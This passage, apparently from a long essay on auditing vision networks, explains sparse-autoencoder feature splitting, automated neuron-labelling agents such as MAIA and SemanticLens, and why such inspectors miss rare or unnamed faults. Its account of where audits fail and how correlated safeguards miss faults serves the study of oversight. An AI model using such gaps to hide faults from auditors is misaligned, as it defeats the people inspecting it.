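Enlarging an incomplete dictionary may only divide the same features more finely, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. The loss helps to explain this because it penalises the sum of the activations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary with those six entries describes a red triangle as 1 of "red" plus 1 of "triangle", for a total of 2. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only "red triangle". By Pythagoras, the vector for a red triangle has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the total is about 1.41.

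Both dictionaries rebuild every vector perfectly, but the one with nine entries has the lower loss. However, it does not show that the network treats colour and shape separately, so it would not help predict what happens with a coloured shape that was not in the data. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every activation in the training set, and it would rebuild them all without explaining any of them.

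The sparsity penalty can also merge features that always occur together. If a network had separate directions for dumbbells and arms, but the arm direction was active whenever the dumbbell direction was, a dictionary could reduce the penalty by using a single entry for "dumbbell with arm". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reconstruct the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. To find out whether the network could recognise a dumbbell without an arm, an auditor would have to test it on an image of one, such as a dumbbell on a rack.

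### What can hide in the remainder

The dictionaries for DINOv2 leave 11 or 12 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. Some of this may be noise, and some may come from features the dictionaries lack. The percentage is a poor guide to how many features are missing, because a rare feature contributes almost nothing to it. Suppose a feature is active at one image position in 100,000 and accounts for the whole activation vector there. Leaving it out of the dictionary would lower the explained variation by only about 0.001 percentage points. An entry in the 32,000-concept dictionary is active for one vector in 4,000 on average, so using an entry for a feature 25 times rarer would do little to reduce the training error.

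That is a problem for auditing, because the faults that ordinary tests miss are often rare. If no training picture activates a feature, that feature contributes nothing to the loss, and a dictionary can learn it only by accident. Feature visualisation can produce inputs that never occur in the data, so it doesn't have this limitation, but someone first has to choose a direction to visualise.

A sparse autoencoder can hide a fault by separating the features whose overlap causes it. The detector that responded to both the stitching on baseballs and sharks' teeth might well have been a case of superposition. If so, a good dictionary would have separate entries for stitching and teeth, and each would look sensible, even though the network made its mistake because the two signals overlapped. In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to small adversarial changes rose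 with the number of features per dimension, though they hesitate to say how much this explains in real networks.

An inspector could look for such overlaps by measuring the angle between each pair of entries in the dictionary. With 32,000 entries there are about 512 million pairs to check, and most of the overlaps would probably be harmless.

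## Automated inspection and the limits of human vocabulary

An inspector who spent one minute on each of the 32,000 entries in the DINOv2 dictionary would need about 533 hours, or thirteen working weeks. At the same speed, the 30 million features that Anthropic had found in one language model by 2025 would take about 250 working years. Researchers have therefore built programs to do the inspection. The earliest ones give each neuron a name, and newer ones also run experiments on it. Nearly all of them produce their findings in ordinary English, which is convenient but becomes a problem when a network contains something English has no word for.

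### Choosing from a list of words

Network Dissection could name only the 1,197 concepts that people had marked in its images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for marked images by using CLIP. Their program works like this:

1. CLIP turns each word on a list, and each photograph in a collection, into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well the word fits the photograph.
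2. The program runs the same photographs through the network under study and records a neuron's average activation on each.
3. It gives the neuron the word whose pattern of good and bad fits best matches the pattern of activations.

The program can use any list of words, and its default is the 20,000 most common in English. It labelled nearly 4,000 neurons across five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

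To measure accuracy, Oikarinen and Weng used the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. When the list was the 1,000 class names, the program picked the right one for 95 per cent of neurons. Accuracy depended heavily on the rule for comparing patterns, since plain cosine similarity got only 15.9 per cent right on the same photographs. For neurons inside the network, where nobody knows the right answer, they judged the descriptions of 500 random neurons and found a good match for 65.5 per cent. At that rate, about 11,000 labels in a dictionary of 32,000 would be poor, and an inspector wouldn't know which ones.

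The program can also name things that are missing from the photographs. Using a collection with no pictures of dogs, it still gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 neurons that detect dog breeds. It identified a heron detector partly from the neuron's responses to dolphins and dinosaurs. This could help an auditor whose photographs may not include the trigger for a fault. But the program can only assign words from the list, and no common word describes a high-low frequency detector. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that single words describe some neurons badly, and that a neuron may do different things at different levels of activation. Their preferred rule uses only the 100 photographs that activate a neuron most, so it would miss anything the neuron does at lower levels.

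### Writing a caption

MILAN, the system that Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, writes a phrase instead of choosing a word. It starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked. If $E$ is this set of regions and $d$ is a possible description, MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

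$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term estimates how likely a person is to describe these regions with $d$. The second estimates how likely people are to use $d$ regardless of the neuron, so subtracting it penalises stock phrases.

Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron that responds to grass, but only near animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person would describe its regions as "animals" with a probability of 0.5 and as "grass near animals" with a probability of 0.1, and that the general probabilities of these phrases are 0.2 and 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$, the specific phrase scores 2.30 and the vague one 0.92. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the vague phrase scores higher, at −0.37 against −1.38. Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 because subtracting the whole second term produced clumsy English. The lower value may be one reason why MILAN sometimes produces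 captions such as "similar color patterns".

MILAN's captions agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection's labels did, with similarity scores of 0.38 and 0.24 on one version of AlexNet. Some captions were very specific, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Hernandez and colleagues also used MILAN to find neurons that responded to human faces in networks trained on pictures with the faces obscured.

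MILAN isn't restricted to a fixed list of labels, but it learned to write captions from 60,000 crowdworkers' descriptions of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. It does less well on subjects outside this collection, and once labelled brass instruments "noodle dishes". *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates such methods, identifies this dependence on one collection as MILAN's main limitation.

The crowdworkers' instructions also affect the captions. The researchers asked them to describe what a set of image regions had in common, which is sensible for most neurons but encourages people to ignore regions that don't fit. One neuron responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's caption left out the cupcakes. The cupcakes were more useful to report, because an auditor could easily have guessed that an ImageNet classifier would detect dogs.

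### An agent that runs experiments

Both of these programs guess a caption without testing it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, an AI agent that tests its guesses. MAIA combines GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, with a set of tools. It writes short programs that fetch the 15 photographs that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a written prompt, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's response. If a neuron's top photographs show bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate one bow tie on a pet and another on a child, and see whether both activate the neuron. It then revises its hypothesis and tests again.

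Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN and with human experts who used MAIA's tools. A language model turned each of the three descriptions of a neuron into prompts for seven images that should activate it and seven that should not. The researchers pooled all 42 prompts, and another language model chose the seven most and seven least relevant to each description. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's and often about as well as the experts'. Pooling helps expose incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but one description mentions only trains, a dog prompted by another description may be among the images chosen as least relevant to it. But if the neuron also responds to cupcakes and none of the three descriptions mentions them, probably none of the 42 prompts will either.

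The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, and asked people which of two descriptions came closer:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first (%) |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 73 |
| MAIA or experts | 53 |
| Experts or MILAN | 83 |

This is a good result for MAIA, although experts described only a quarter of the neurons. It is weaker evidence about unanticipated features, because every correct answer for the artificial neurons was something people had already put into words. The researchers took these neurons' concepts from the crowdworkers' descriptions and used only concepts simple enough for an existing program to find in a picture.

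MAIA also helped reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. The researchers took a classifier trained on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, and asked the agent which of 50 neurons reliably detected a breed against any background. On pictures with the backgrounds swapped, a classifier that used only the 22 neurons it chose was 83.7 per cent accurate, compared with 73.1 per cent for the original. Choosing the same number of neurons using pictures without the misleading backgrounds gave slightly higher accuracy, at 86.5 per cent. The researchers had told the agent what kind of fault to check for. When they gave it the more open task of finding images that an ImageNet classifier handled badly, they reported only "broad failure categories".

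MAIA's image tools limit what it can discover. The generator was unreliable when asked for a flagpole without a flag, which is the picture an auditor needs to tell whether a neuron detects the pole or the flag. The editor sometimes failed to remove an object. Better image generation improved MAIA's descriptions. A more basic limit is that MAIA can generate only what it can describe in a prompt, whereas feature visualisation can produce a pattern that nobody has described.

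Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA shows confirmation bias and draws conclusions from too few images. To reduce the bias, they let it get image descriptions from a second copy of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments. They still recommend human supervision and warn that MAIA may miss faults.

### Newer systems

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) addresses the tendency to draw hasty conclusions. Its agent, SAIA, checks whether its final description predicts the responses to newly generated images, and resumes testing if the prediction fails. This should catch descriptions that are too broad or wrong. It may miss a second meaning that the description leaves out, because the new images depend on that description.

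Agents of this type are still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to name entries in learned dictionaries, allowing it up to 25 rounds of experiments before it must answer. The answer must be a "specific visual concept" followed by a short label, a reasonable format for a feature that has a name.

Neuroscientists have adopted the approach too. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) studies visual neurons in monkeys. A program writes detailed captions for the 15 images that activate a neuron most and the 15 that activate it least, and a language model then looks for differences between the two sets of captions. Converting the images to text makes sense because current models compare many texts more reliably than many pictures. But the language model can't detect anything the captions omit, such as a blur on one side of each picture.

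*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious of these systems for an auditor. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects about 30 strongly activating examples, crops them to the relevant part, converts them to vectors with CLIP or a similar model, and averages the vectors. A user can then search the network by typing a phrase, as they might search a photo library.

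The auditor can also supply two lists of concepts, one that the network should use and one that it should not. For a network that diagnoses skin cancer, the first list could come from the ABCDE rule, a checklist that dermatologists use for suspicious moles. SemanticLens compares every neuron with both lists and classes those that match neither as "unexpected". This improves on a concept test because, although the auditor still has to write the lists, she can use them to set aside what she already understands and look at the rest.

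The averaging is a problem, though. Dreyer and colleagues describe it as smoothing that removes background noise, and it does, but it can also remove a rare second meaning. Suppose 27 of a neuron's examples show dogs and three show cupcakes, and that the vectors for dogs and cupcakes have length 1 and are at right angles. The average is 0.9 of "dog" plus 0.1 of "cupcake", and its similarity to "dog" is

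$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.994$$

A neuron that responded only to dogs would score 1. If "dog" is on the list of valid concepts, SemanticLens will also class the neuron with three odd examples out of 30 as valid, and the auditor will have no reason to look at it. Dreyer and colleagues also measure how polysemantic each neuron is, which might flag it, but three odd examples are easy to mistake for noise.

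### Gorillas and language models

All these systems rely on a model to notice what is strange about a set of images. In *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), Chiraag Gohel tested how observant two such models are by repeating the gorilla experiment on them. He gave ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the data on steps and body mass index, and used the same open-ended instructions as for the students without hypotheses, which were to examine the data and say what they noticed.

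Both models made a scatter plot, which alone should have revealed the gorilla, and both then reported averages and correlations. When Gohel asked Claude to look at the plot closely, it said only that the values seemed artificially limited to certain ranges. When he uploaded the plot as a picture, ChatGPT described an unintentional "artistic pattern", and Claude concluded from the curves and gaps that the data were probably artificial. Claude's conclusion was correct and useful, but neither model mentioned a gorilla.

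*OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset*, an undated blog post, describes a similar result with OpenAI's data analysis tool. The tool drew several charts, one of which showed the gorilla, and then reported a highly significant difference between men and women. When asked directly about the gorilla in the chart, it responded as if the question were a figure of speech.

Gohel ran only one conversation with each model, and other people soon got different results. In *Are LLMs able to notice the “gorilla in the data”?*, a discussion thread about the post, mariofilho (2025) gave the picture to a version of Gemini 2.0, which immediately identified the points as a monkey. Another reader's ChatGPT 4o described a cartoonish figure and, when asked what it looked like, identified it as a gorilla or monkey. Other readers got Baby Yoda and Pepe the Frog. These are anecdotes, and the readers knew the answer when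 they chose their questions. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

One suggestion in the thread is that Gohel's models failed because they had already spent the conversation discussing statistics. If so, the earlier messages affected the models as the three hypotheses may have affected the students. Another likely cause is that the models wrote the code for a chart but didn't receive the chart as an image. An inspection agent should therefore receive the displays it creates as images, preferably in a fresh conversation. MAIA's second copy of GPT-4V is a step in this direction.

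Gohel points out that such indifference to patterns can be useful, because people see patterns that aren't there, such as faces in clouds, and a model that doesn't could restrain them. This may be true of data analysis, but MAIA's confirmation bias is a reason not to count on it.

### Concepts that have no name

A better observer would still have to describe what it found. The circuits team faced this problem with the high-low frequency detectors, and solved it by making up a name, but only after working out what the neurons did. Other researchers could then look for the same detectors in other networks, and anyone could now add the phrase to CLIP-Dissect's list.

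Chess offers a test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts before anyone has named them. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for concepts that human players don't have.

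They represented a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activation space. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares the line of play it prefers with others that it rejects. If $z_i^+$ is an activation vector from a preferred line and $z_i^-$ is the corresponding vector from a rejected one, the researchers looked for the sparsest direction that separates them:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_i^+ \geq v \cdot z_i^- \ \text{for every } i$$

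In practice the program allows some exceptions, and it has to exclude the useless answer $v = 0$. No one specifies what the direction should mean.

Most directions found like this would be worthless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They first trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the training helped the weaker version choose the stronger version's moves in new positions. They then tested whether the concept was new by comparing how well they could reconstruct its direction from activations on human games and on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games.

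In the final test, four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, having learned from examples without a definition of any concept.

Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style. Still, the study suggests that people can learn something new from a network without having words for it, although grandmasters are unusually good pupils and chess has a clear measure of success. The novelty filter could also be useful to auditors, because it uses the record of human play to discard what people already know. The other filter would suit them less well, because it keeps concepts that help a student play better, and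 a fault in a classifier may be an accident of its training data that helps with nothing.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide the world up differently, so forcing a machine's concepts into existing words will distort them. They propose that researchers coin new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative.

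Researchers have added words to a language model by training only the vectors that represent those words. One new word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied. The method works, but people already understand length and variety, so these examples teach human concepts to a machine. Teaching a machine's concepts to people is harder, and matters more for finding unknown faults. A new word for a strange feature is only a label until somebody can predict when the feature will be active. Researchers could test that as Schut and colleagues did, by showing people examples and seeing whether they recognise new ones.

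### Whether to trust the inspector

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah admits to disliking automated interpretability on aesthetic grounds. He compares it to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no person can follow. He worries more about whether auditors could trust the inspecting system. He thinks there may be ways to solve this, but many of them would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safeguards.

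Two safeguards that each miss 20 per cent of faults will together miss only 4 per cent if their failures are independent. But if the second misses 80 per cent of the faults that got past the first, together they miss 16 per cent, so the second adds very little.

CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod when the apple had a handwritten label reading "iPod". CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens can both use CLIP to decide what pictures show. If a neuron responded to apples and many of its example images had writing on them, either tool might name the neuron after the writing. An auditor who used CLIP to check a classifier built on CLIP would be especially likely to miss the fault, since both could share the same confusion. A different model would help only if it had learned from sufficiently different data.

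The main argument for automation is that people can't keep up without it. Olah thinks there is a significant chance that automation will be very important, because AI is improving exponentially and interpretability may need to benefit from the same trend. Early results on language models give some reason to doubt that automation will keep pace. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of research in the field, Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations improved slowly as the explaining model grew, but became much worse as the model under study grew. However, people don't set a very high standard. Judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' about half the time, and an agent can run dozens of experiments on a neuron that a person would study for only a minute.

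Olah suggests a compromise in which AI speeds up the work and people verify the important parts. This works well for the faults an agent reports, because a person can repeat the experiment. It is harder to verify that the agent was right to pass over everything else. A person could check a random sample of the features the agent considered harmless. If she examined 300 and found nothing wrong, she could be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent were faulty, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. In a dictionary of 32,000 entries, that would still allow about 320 faulty ones. The calculation also assumes that she would recognise a fault that has no name.
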